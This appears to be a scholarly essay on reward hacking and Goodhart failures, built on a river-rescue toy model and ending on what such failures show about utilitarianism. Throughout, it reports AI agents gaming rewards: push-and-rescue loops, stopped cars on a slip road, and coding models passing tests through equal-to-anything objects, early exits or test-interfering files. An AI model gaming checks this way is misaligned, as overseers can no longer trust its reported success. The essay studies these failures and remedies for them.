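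Lubbers attributes the loops to the freedom of the text commands, since a player can do something immoral in almost any situation, such as hitting themselves. An agent can therefore reach a high harm total by repeating a petty offense, without committing an elaborate crime. The labels influenced the agent's choices directly and were not part of its reward, and the experiment covered one game with two runs per agent. But the loop has the same structure as repeatedly pulling one person out of a river. The good-act labels in Jiminy Cricket could fail in this way too. They give degree 3 to saving a life and degree 1 to an ordinary transaction, so an agent rewarded for their sum could match the reward for a rescue by making three purchases.

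## Why stronger optimization can widen the gap

A rescue count that is a fair guide for a weakly optimizing agent can become a poor one as optimization gets stronger. In the river example, an agent earns 1 point each time a person comes out of the water, and it can push them back in. Suppose the designers' hidden performance measure adds 1 for each step that leaves the person safe and subtracts 1 for each step that leaves them in the water. With a discount factor of 0.9, three policies compare as follows.

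| Policy | Rescue count | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | −10 |
| Rescue once and stop | 1 | 10 |
| Rescue and push in a loop | 5.26 | 0.53 |

Both measures rank idling last. They disagree only about which of the other two policies is better.

If the agent chooses each policy with a probability proportional to *e*^(*b* × count), *b* sets the strength of optimization. When *b* is 0, the agent ignores the count and chooses each policy a third of the time. As *b* grows, the agent chooses the policy with the highest count more often.

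| *b* | Idle | Rescue once | Loop | Average count | Average hidden performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 24% | 56% | 3.21 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 9% | 14% | 77% | 4.18 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% | 5.18 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 5.26 | 0.53 |

Hidden performance rises until *b* is about 0.4 and then falls, while the count rises throughout. As *b* increases, the agent chooses the good policy, the single rescue, less and less often from the start, but performance improves at first because the agent gives up idling even faster. Once the agent hardly ever idles, a higher *b* only moves it from the single rescue to the loop.

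In this model, the slope of hidden performance is the covariance between the count and hidden performance, weighted by how often the agent currently chooses each policy. Designers who tested the count on a weak agent would find a positive correlation, but it turns negative as the agent improves.

The fall from 0.86 to 0.53 is small, partly because the loop was easy to find. If the agent initially chooses the loop only 1 per cent of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two policies, hidden performance climbs to about 2.8 before it falls to 0.53, so the count looks like a good reward for longer.

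*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example with a steeper fall. A language model can give three answers, with acceptability scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and rewards of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, respectively. The worst answer has the highest reward, but the model initially gives it only 2 per cent of the time. As optimization strengthens under the exponential rule above, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 as the best answer replaces the middle one, then falls to 0.4 as the worst answer replaces the best.

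*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates the effect of optimizing a flawed measure to the size of the measure's errors. As very large errors become more common relative to variation in the true goal, extra optimization goes from helpful to useless and then to harmful.

### When two rewards cannot come apart

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when designers can rule out such a reversal. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

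J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*. The rescue count and the hidden measure are hackable because the loop beats the single rescue on the count, 5.26 to 1, and loses on hidden performance, 0.53 to 10.

In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its reward counts each clean room as 1. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the count never ranks a less valuable plan above a more valuable one. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the count ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning the third alone, even though the first two are worth only 2.5 together. A count of rescued boats would fail in the same way if one boat carried more people than two others combined.

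Their main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes all small variations on some policy, such as the set of all policies that may choose actions at random. In such a set, an unhackable pair of rewards must rank the policies in the same order, unless one reward gives all policies the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each reward has a fixed direction of improvement. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other.

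Rewarding only the first rescue shows why random policies matter. This reward gives the three river policies returns of 0, 1 and 1, which is consistent with their hidden ranking. But an agent that tosses a coin at each step to decide whether to pull the person out, and leaves them safe afterwards, has a return of 0.91, below the loop's 1, although its hidden performance is 8.18 and the loop's is 0.53. The reward per safe step always ranks policies correctly, because hidden performance here is exactly twice the return from that reward, minus 10.

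The theorem still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness. It does not extend to finite lists of policies, for which Skalse and colleagues proved that a designer can always find an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which derives the main theorem in another way, corrects the finite-list result by requiring that the points recording how often each policy takes each action do not all lie on one line.

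The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it. The reversal might involve a policy that has a low observed reward and excellent results but that no agent would ever discover. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking".

Their definition also leaves out ties. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compared two hand-written policies in 20 layouts of a grid. One hid the dirt it stood on and got an observed reward of 24.0 and a hidden score of 0. The other carried dirt to a bin and got an observed reward of 23.9 and a hidden score of 3.6. If the observed rewards had been equal, this pair would not have counted as a reversal, yet an agent with the maximum reward could still have cleaned nothing.

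*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by what optimization produces, a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. It starts with a reference policy under which the observed and true rewards are correlated. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) restates it, reward hacking occurs when the optimized policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Whether the loop in the river example counts as reward hacking therefore depends on the reference policy. The loop does better than an agent that picks one of the three policies at random, which scores 0.18, but it is reward hacking if the reference is the coin-tossing rescuer.

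### Why hidden performance rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later actions given less weight. The points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and the deterministic policies are at its corners. Training moves the agent's point roughly in the direction that increases the observed reward fastest.

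If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction that increases hidden performance fastest, the reward and hidden performance both improve while the point is inside the shape. When the point reaches a side, it has to turn and move along that side, which may reduce hidden performance. It turns again at each further side, and hidden performance may fall after any of these turns.

For the river, the shape is a triangle whose corners are idling, the single rescue and the loop. The directions for the count and hidden performance are about 86 degrees apart. From the centre of the triangle, the steepest path for the count first raises hidden performance from 0.18 to 0.84, and some of the extra rescues come from waiting less. The path then meets a side where the agent never waits while somebody is in the water. From there, the agent can make more rescues only by pushing the person in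 more often, and hidden performance falls to 0.53.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in gridworlds, grids with a cliff edge, randomly generated problems and tree-shaped ones. For each problem they drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed it with the other in different proportions to make the observed rewards. Across 30,400 data points, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of experiments. The falls were less severe for agents that gave little weight to the future. This is consistent with the river, where a lower discount factor makes the loop less attractive.

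The 19.3 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often real reward functions fail. The researchers counted any fall, however small, and they drew the rewards at random, whereas designers write them for a purpose.

#### Stopping early

The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. The designer sets an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the observed and true rewards. Training stops when the observed reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the fastest possible rate. At that point, the path has turned so far that at least one possible true reward within the limit would start to fall.

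In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true reward. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, because it guards against the worst true reward that the limit allows, even though the true reward would have kept rising in most cases.

In the river, the rule with a limit of 86 degrees stops training at the side of the triangle, where hidden performance is 0.84. This avoids the fall to 0.53, but the best policy scores 10, so most of the loss comes from the count and stopping early cannot recover it. The rule also depends on a good estimate of the angle. A designer who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 45 degrees would let training continue to the loop.

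*Correlated Proxies* limits optimization in another way, by penalizing the agent for visiting states and taking actions that are rare under a trusted base policy. If the base policy came from rescuers who almost never push anybody in, the loop would incur a large penalty. In the paper's tests, this method led to higher true reward than the usual method, which compares action probabilities but not how often the agent reaches each state.

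### More capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a flawed reward. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulations: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin treatment and the video game Riverraid. They made agents more capable mainly by enlarging their neural networks, and in some tests by training them longer or giving them finer control or better information.

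With five of the nine rewards, more capable agents earned less true reward. In four of those cases, the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size. In one, the agent controlled cars joining a motorway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars, although the designers wanted short journeys. Agents with small networks merged into the traffic. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did average journey time, because the stopped cars made no progress. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks would have had little reason to expect this.

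Observed and true reward were positively correlated in most cases, including some where agents hacked the reward. Pan and colleagues also tried to identify bad agents by comparing their actions with a trusted agent's, but every detector performed poorly on at least one task.

Greater capability did not always hurt. In Riverraid, the proxy reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored higher on both rewards. Some of the failures are debatable. In the insulin task, the more capable agents reduced the patient's health risk but raised the cost of treatment. This counted as a failure because the researchers had chosen treatment cost as the true reward.

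Newer results for language models are mixed too. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tests of individual features, then ran hidden tests that combined them. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between visible and hidden scores. But a weak model can fail the hidden tests through lack of skill, so the gap does not measure exploitation alone. Letting the same agents search for longer did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings widened it. General skill and pressure to raise a score can therefore have opposite effects on the gap.

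*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, draws no general conclusion about the effect of model size from the published rates. But it cites a comparison within one model family, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, varied model size while keeping the coding task and training the same. After training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters hacked the tests 8 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent at 7 billion and 65 per cent at 14 billion. In Boat Race, even the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the loop of stepping back and forth over a tile. This takes much less skill than defeating a test program, so the size at which hacking begins depends on the exploit.

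In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove an extreme version of this pattern for agents with a fixed reward for outcomes. Under their conditions, random behaviour is safe and great competence leads to catastrophe, but the right limit on capability gives good results. The river has such a limit at *b* = 0.4, but designers could find it only by measuring hidden performance.

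### Closing one loophole

Designers who discover an exploit naturally remove it and continue training. Beigi and colleagues tested this approach with the 14-billion-parameter model, which they trained on programming problems. The reward was the share of tests passed, and a solution could exploit the test program in three ways: by returning an object that counted as equal to any answer, ending the program early, or adding a file that interfered with the tests.

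As in the river example, performance in the training run rose and then fell. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49 per cent near step 100 and then fell to 12 per cent, while the pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86 per cent. At about step 180, when roughly 40 per cent of solutions were hacks, the researchers copied the model and continued training each copy with two of the three weaknesses fixed.

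After 60 more steps, the model was mostly exploiting the one weakness left in each copy, which accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of the hacks. The hack rate was 61 per cent where the model could still use the equal-to-anything object, 54 per cent where it could add a file, and 49 per cent where it could end the program early. Without any fixes, the rate levelled off at about 65 per cent, so fixing two of the three weaknesses lowered it by only about 4 to 16 percentage points.

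Another copy trained on the complete tests, and its hack rate fell to 3 per cent, but it kept the ability to hack. When the flawed tests returned 80 steps later, its hack rate rose back above 25 per cent within 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164.

These results come from coding tasks, where any one of the three exploits was enough to pass the tests. A partial fix can do more good when the remaining exploit earns less reward. In the river, a penalty of 1 point per push ends the push loop, but the agent can still gain by leaving the gap in the railing open. If the person has a one in five chance of slipping through the gap at each step, and closing it takes no time, leaving it open returns 2.37 points and closing it returns 1. With the gap open, hidden performance is 6.95, which is short of 10 but far better than the push loop's 0.53.

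Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied repeated fixes outside coding. They trained language models to score well under 72 simulated sets of rules, on matters such as airline tickets and drug patents, and added a new rule whenever a model found a loophole. In five of the simulations, they continued for 100 rounds, and the models kept finding loopholes, often by adapting the old trick to comply with the new rule's wording. But the highest scores mostly came early, so later loopholes tended to be worth less. Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many of the known loopholes the models found. Language models also ran the simulations and wrote the new rules, and better-written rules might have worked for longer.

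Broader repairs have worked better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that securing the test environment in several ways at once cut the exploit rate of language-model agents from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in task success. No single measure achieved half of that reduction. However, the benchmark tested models that had already finished training, so they had no chance to learn ways around the new defences.

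*Countdown-Code* (2026) took a model that had already learned to hack and trained it with a penalty for each detected hack. Hacking fell below 20 per cent and the true reward recovered. Removing hacks from the model's earlier training examples worked better, keeping hacking near zero throughout. Both methods require a way to detect hacks, and a wrong answer to a puzzle is easier to detect than a rescue that the agent itself made necessary.

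## What the experiments can and cannot show about welfare-maximizing agents

A gamed rescue count can look like evidence against utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one producing the most welfare, with everyone's welfare counting equally. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent that maximized a count of rescues did something terrible.
2. A count of rescues is a measure of welfare.
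3. An agent built to maximize welfare would therefore do terrible things too.
4. It would do them outside the experiment, to real people.

The argument can fail at every step, starting with the assumption that the agent maximized anything. The "Utilitarian" rescue vehicle that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested didn't maximize anything, because it planned only one pick-up ahead. When hazards slowed it down, it saved fewer people than two of the other agents, although it could have taken the same routes they did. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues still write that the results reveal "the limitations of purely utilitarian reasoning".

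### The utilitarian reply

A utilitarian can also deny that the count measured welfare. In the river example, the loop of pushing and rescuing scores higher than a single rescue on the count but far lower on the hidden measure, which is a crude proxy for the person's welfare. Anyone who condemns the loop for harming the person is applying the utilitarian's own standard, so the example is evidence against the count as a measure of welfare, not against utilitarianism.

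The same reply applies to the people left to freeze on the ice and the bystanders knocked off a bridge on the way to a rescue, but not to cases where welfare goes up and the behaviour still seems wrong. In the trolley grids, a count of all harm favours pushing a large man onto the track to save several others. A rescue vehicle might abandon the person it was sent to save because it can save two people elsewhere. These are old objections to utilitarianism, about rights and promises, and the experiments do not strengthen them because the results follow from the numbers that the designers put in.

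Utilitarians also distinguish a *criterion of rightness*, which states what makes an act right, from a *decision procedure*, a method for choosing acts. Someone who accepts utilitarianism as a criterion can recommend that an agent follow simple rules if agents that follow them do more good. When hazards took extra time, the vehicle that protected its assignment saved more people than any other, so a utilitarian choosing among the five agents would have picked it.

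### Every agent needs a measure

Critics can answer that nobody can train an agent on welfare itself. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) points out that a machine can apply act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its consequences, only if utility is defined and quantified. Designers have to reward something they can record, such as survivors or reported happiness, and the agent may exploit any gap between that measure and welfare. Gabriel warns in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that even an almost correct objective could have a disastrous optimum. Utilitarians may be right to blame the measure for every failure and still be unable to build a safe agent.

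This is a good reason for caution about building such agents, but it applies to other moral theories too. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains that a utility function can express rule-based ethics, so an agent may be maximizing its compliance with rules. Such an agent also needs detectors, which it can exploit. The taxi that Alcaraz trained waited until evening so that a speed limit would no longer apply. This behavior doesn't refute rule-based ethics, and for the same reason, an agent that games a measure of welfare doesn't refute the theory that welfare should be maximized.

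A welfare measure seems harder to protect from Goodhart failures than a simple rule. Once an agent fully complies with a ban on pushing people, it has nothing more to gain from the ban. A welfare total can usually go higher, so the agent has a reason to keep searching for unusual situations with very high scores, where the measure is least reliable. Detecting a push also takes much simpler code than measuring how well somebody's life is going.

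Designers can weaken the rejoinder by building agents that do not take the written reward at face value. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed treating it as evidence of what the designers wanted, given the situations they had in mind. Suppose designers wrote "1 point per rescue" for a world in which nobody could push anyone. They might have valued either rescues or safety, since the two would have gone together. An agent that can push people should consider both possibilities. With safety scored by the hidden measure, the loop is worth 5.26 if rescues matter and 0.53 if safety does, while the single rescue is worth 1 if rescues matter and 10 if safety does. An agent that chooses the policy with the best worst case will therefore rescue the person once and stop, though measuring the two aims on different scales could reverse this choice. The method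 also depends on the agent considering the right aim.

### Does reinforcement learning bring in utilitarianism?

Roff (2020), in *Expected Utilitarianism*, argues that reinforcement learning builds in a moral theory, "a brute form of hedonistic act utilitarianism". Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Roff draws several parallels. Designers set the reward from outside the agent, much as utilitarians take the good to be independent of anyone's opinion. A learning agent and a utilitarian each choose the act they expect to do the most good over time. The agent learns what is good from reward and the utilitarian from pleasure or pain, neither of which is itself a moral signal.

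Roff concludes that several problems in AI safety are old problems for utilitarians. She compares reward hacking to Jeremy Bentham's remark that pushpin, a trivial game, is worth as much as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. She compares agents that tamper with their own inputs to people who plug into Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which supplies perfect experiences in place of a real life. Her suggested remedies include giving agents several objectives, adding a constraint such as fairness, and letting an agent reach a point where it has enough reward.

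The parallels show that reinforcement learning and utilitarianism share a structure, so a general objection to maximizing will apply to both. A learning agent need not be a utilitarian, though, because utilitarianism also specifies what to maximize. The robot that crossed a room for milk and ran over quiet babies was maximizing its return, but that return did not include anyone's welfare. The people in some of Roff's own examples also disregard the welfare of others. One person jumps a queue because their time feels more valuable, and another plays pushpin and neglects his children. A utilitarian would include the delay to everyone else in the queue and the harm to the children. These examples are objections to egoism, which Roff herself distinguishes from utilitarianism.

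The experience machine is a more serious challenge because it does not depend on a faulty measure. If pleasure is all that matters, an agent that measured pleasure perfectly might have good reason to put everybody in such machines. This is an objection to hedonism, and it would hold even if no agent had ever gamed a reward.

Roff also doubts that utilitarians can separate the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure. Reinforcement learning can separate the two quite easily. Training selects policies by their return, but the finished policy may just be a list of one move for each cell of a grid, which an agent follows without calculating consequences.

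Gabriel quotes Roff's comparison but concludes only that reinforcement learning probably fits consequentialist theories more easily than others. It is less obvious how to use it for a theory on which people need only have enough, or for one on which they have rights that no gain in total welfare can override. The experiments support this weaker conclusion better than Roff's. In Pac-Man, researchers needed a penalty worth about eight ghosts to approximate a ban on eating ghosts.

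### What a single reward can represent

Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, which studies what moral standards have in common with other standards, such as those of self-interest. They start with the textbook description of an agent maximizing its own reward and interpret that reward as the agent's self-interest. Morality then needs a separate reward function, because what is best for the agent can be morally wrong. On this reading, the agent in the river is more like a lifeguard paid for each rescue than a utilitarian.

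Even a separate moral reward represents only one way an act can be good. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for dinner and comes across a drowning child. Saving the child is right overall, but the promise still matters, which is why the rescuer owes the friend an apology. If the rescue is worth 10 points and the broken promise subtracts 3, the agent receives 7. It could also receive 7 for a smaller good deed that broke no promise, so nobody can tell from the reward alone whether an apology is owed.

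Knoks and Slavkovik apply this account to three earlier proposals. One is "Cake or Death", a deliberately odd problem from Abel and colleagues, in which an agent does not know whether the right act is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking earns 1 point if it is right, killing earns 3 if it is right, and the best policy is to ask first. Knoks and Slavkovik object that this set-up makes killing three people the morally best act whenever the answer is to kill them. They prefer a method from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, which gives each value its own reward and ranks the values. However, a fixed ranking cannot make a promise matter less than someone's welfare in one case and more in another.

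This account clarifies when it makes sense to call a learned policy moral, but it does not predict how agents will behave. Its objection is to using one number for a morality with several independent parts. This is not an objection to utilitarianism, because utilitarians believe that only one thing ultimately matters, so a single moral reward fits their view.

There are also mathematical limits on what a reward can express. A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that there are some tasks no Markov reward can express. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) finds that such rewards can express almost no tasks that combine several objectives, involve attitudes to risk, or depend on what could happen as well as what does.

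Fairness can be difficult to express through rewards for outcomes. Suppose two people are in the water and the agent has one life jacket. Some people would want the agent to choose at random, so that both have an equal chance. If throwing the jacket to one person returns *x* and throwing it to the other returns *y*, choosing at random returns the average of *x* and *y*. An average cannot be higher than both numbers, so no reward for the outcomes can make the random choice strictly best. A designer could add a coin toss as a separate action and reward that, but would then have to identify fair procedures by hand. A utilitarian designer would not need to do this, because if both people would benefit equally, tossing the coin does no more good than saving either of them.

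### What a small world can prove

A world with a few states is enough to prove that a reward's optimal policy is bad. The river calculation holds for any agent that maximizes the rescue count in that world, however capable it is. A more capable agent may be more likely to find the loop, as the previous section described.

The calculation does not show how often designers choose such rewards. The best evidence comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), which asked 30 people with research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for an agent in a small grid. The agent's goal was to be hungry for as few of its 200 steps as possible. It could eat only when it was not thirsty, and food and water were in different corners. Sixteen of the 30 wrote rewards whose best policy failed in at least one layout. One participant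 gave 0.3 points for every step on which the agent was hungry but not thirsty, so the best policy was to stay at the water and keep drinking.

Most participants had scored each situation by how good it seemed, without working out how the scores would add up over time. A designer who gives points for each rescue could easily make the same mistake. But the participants had only an hour for a single task with no moral content, so the 53 per cent figure is not an estimate for rescue counts. The failures also depended on the map, since 25 of the 30 rewards worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite ones. A reward that passes its test in one grid may therefore fail in a very similar one.

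#### Traps and accidents

In many gridworlds, the designers included the exploit deliberately. Leike and colleagues put the bucket in the tomato garden to see whether agents would use it. The result shows what two algorithms do when such an exploit is available, but not how often environments contain one. Unplanned cases are better evidence that the problem arises in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found that most of the clear examples so far came from toy environments such as the boat game CoastRunners, though some systems already in use had also gamed their objectives and caused harm.

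*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a more recent accident that is closer to the rescue cases. The study compared methods in which language models write reward code for simulated robots and revise it after seeing the results. In one task, which nobody had designed to produce this kind of failure, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One trained robot scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. That would cause a real patient severe pain, which the reward largely failed to measure.

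The same study shows that hidden performance is harder to establish in realistic worlds. Two of the researchers watched videos of the robots and rated how well each robot completed its task. Their ratings correlated strongly with the benchmark scores for simple arm movements (0.78) but only weakly for tasks that involved helping patients (0.36), where a viewer cannot see how hard the robot is pressing.

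#### People who are only cells

The people in these simulated worlds have no experiences. The simulation records only whether the person in the river is in the water or out of it. The experiments therefore cannot test whether an agent could recognize suffering or tell a good life from a bad one, and an agent built to maximize welfare would have to do both.

The simulated people seldom react to what the agent does, and reactions can change which policy is best. If the person rescued from the river walked away after half of the rescues, before the agent could push them back in, the return from repeatedly pushing them in and rescuing them would fall from 5.26 to 1.68. That would still beat the return from a single rescue, but by much less. Real people would also call for help or switch the agent off.

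Some of the human judgments are also artificial. Researchers programmed both Wu and Lin's "humans" and the "expert" in Peschl and colleagues' experiments, so an agent that matches such data has recovered a rule that the researchers wrote. This doesn't show whether it would learn as well from people, who are inconsistent and disagree with one another.

#### Few runs and no search

Training results vary by chance, and many of these studies trained only a few agents. Ecoffet and Lehman used one run for each variant, and Singh and colleagues used three. If an exploit appears in one in five runs on average, a study with three runs has about a 50% chance of missing it.

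More runs alone would not be enough, because the training settings also matter. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed the real task. The rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 had almost nothing in common. In 1,000 further runs, one reward led to at least four times as much success at 0.8 as at 0.99. Good behaviour under one setting is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound.

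Several of the rescue and harm studies did not check for exploits, so they may have missed some. But researchers are more likely to write up a striking failure than an agent that behaved as intended. It is hard to say which of these effects distorts the published record more.

#### Behaviour in new situations

An agent may also behave differently outside its training environment, even if its reward was correct. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, trained an agent to collect apples in a grid with monsters, which it could fend off by picking up shields. It earned a point for each apple, lost one for each attack and got nothing for a shield. Monsters were almost always present during its 25-step training episodes. In 200-step tests, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on, but it kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than an agent trained on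 long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes fixed the problem.

The last step of the argument against welfare maximizers can therefore fail even if the earlier steps hold. An agent that games a rescue count in a grid might behave quite differently elsewhere. For the same reason, an agent trained on a perfect measure of welfare might not promote welfare in a new situation.

### How the field builds its agents

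The review by Vishwanath and colleagues suggests that few experiments bear directly on welfare maximizers. They narrowed 605 search results to 62 papers according to their introduction, or 48 according to their methods section. They classed a study as consequentialist by default if it did not explicitly encode rules or norms. The 11 studies in that group include MACHIAVELLI, whose main agents play for game points, and Peschl and colleagues' work on parcels and fire extinguishers. Neither study tried to build a welfare-maximizing agent, so the consequentialist label is poor evidence that a study shows how such agents behave.

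The worlds are just as varied, and only games about sharing resources recurred across many teams. Another common type was a grid with forbidden areas, which Vishwanath and colleagues often found hard to distinguish from an ordinary safety exercise. Only two were moderately sophisticated simulations, one of an electricity grid and one of a financial market. Vishwanath and colleagues warn against "anecdotal ethics", in which developers build methods around their own moral judgments. They did not record how many times each team trained its agents or whether anyone searched for exploits, so their review cannot give a failure rate either.

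### A test for reported failures

A reader who comes across a new report of a misbehaving agent can check what kind of failure it is:

1. Write down the stated reward, the discount factor, what the state contains, how long a step lasts and what ends an episode.
2. Work out the best policy for that reward.
3. Compare the best policy with what the agent did, and score both on what the designers wanted.

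*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examined ten papers and found only one that fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode.

In a small world, a reader can find the best policy by *value iteration*, the method that Booth and colleagues used to check their participants' rewards. It gives every state a value of zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the next state, until the values stop changing. In the river example, the values settle at 5.26 when the person is in the water and 4.74 when the person is on the bank. From the bank, pushing the person in is worth 0.9 × 5.26 = 4.74 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 4.74 = 4.26. The fault is therefore in the reward, because pushing is the best policy under it.

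The comparison separates failures that need different repairs.

| Best policy for the stated reward | What the agent did | Name for the failure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Followed it | Goodhart failure | The bucket in the tomato garden |
| Bad, but good with a higher discount factor | Followed it | Short-sightedness | The people abandoned on the raft (calculated) |
| A good policy and a bad one tie | Settled on the bad one | Goodhart failure that better learning may not fix | The trained models looping in Boat Race |
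| Good | Did worse, in a familiar situation | Poor learning or planning | Rainbow drinking the whisky |
| Good | Competently pursued something else in a new situation | Goal misgeneralization | The agent that kept collecting shields |
| Good | Broke down in a new situation | Capability misgeneralization | An agent of Shah and colleagues that got stuck when its view was upside down |
| Bad or tied | Earned little reward | Poor learning, with no evidence of an exploit | GPT-5-mini in Boat Race |

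*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces misaligned behaviour to two sources, flawed specifications and goal misgeneralization. These can be hard to tell apart from behaviour alone because, as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, a flawed reward can also work well in training and fail only in new situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that both faults can occur in one agent, so a case may belong in more than one row.

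Nobody can compute the best policy in a large world, but a reader with access to the environment can write a bad policy by hand and see how it scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this for simulated humanoid robots that were supposed to walk and crawl. Some trained robots had earned high scores by flailing about, which might have been a quirk of the learning algorithm. The researchers scripted one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the rewards themselves allowed strange behaviour. This check can prove that a reward is flawed but not that it is safe, because there may be a bad policy with a high score that nobody has tried.

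Using the failure as evidence about utilitarianism also requires comparing the best policy for the stated reward with the policy that would produce the most welfare. In the river, these policies differ, so the loop results from a fault in the reward's count. In the trolley grid, pushing the large man is the best policy by both measures, at least if welfare depends only on the number of people hurt. Someone who still thinks the push is wrong disagrees with utilitarianism itself, and training more agents will not settle that disagreement.
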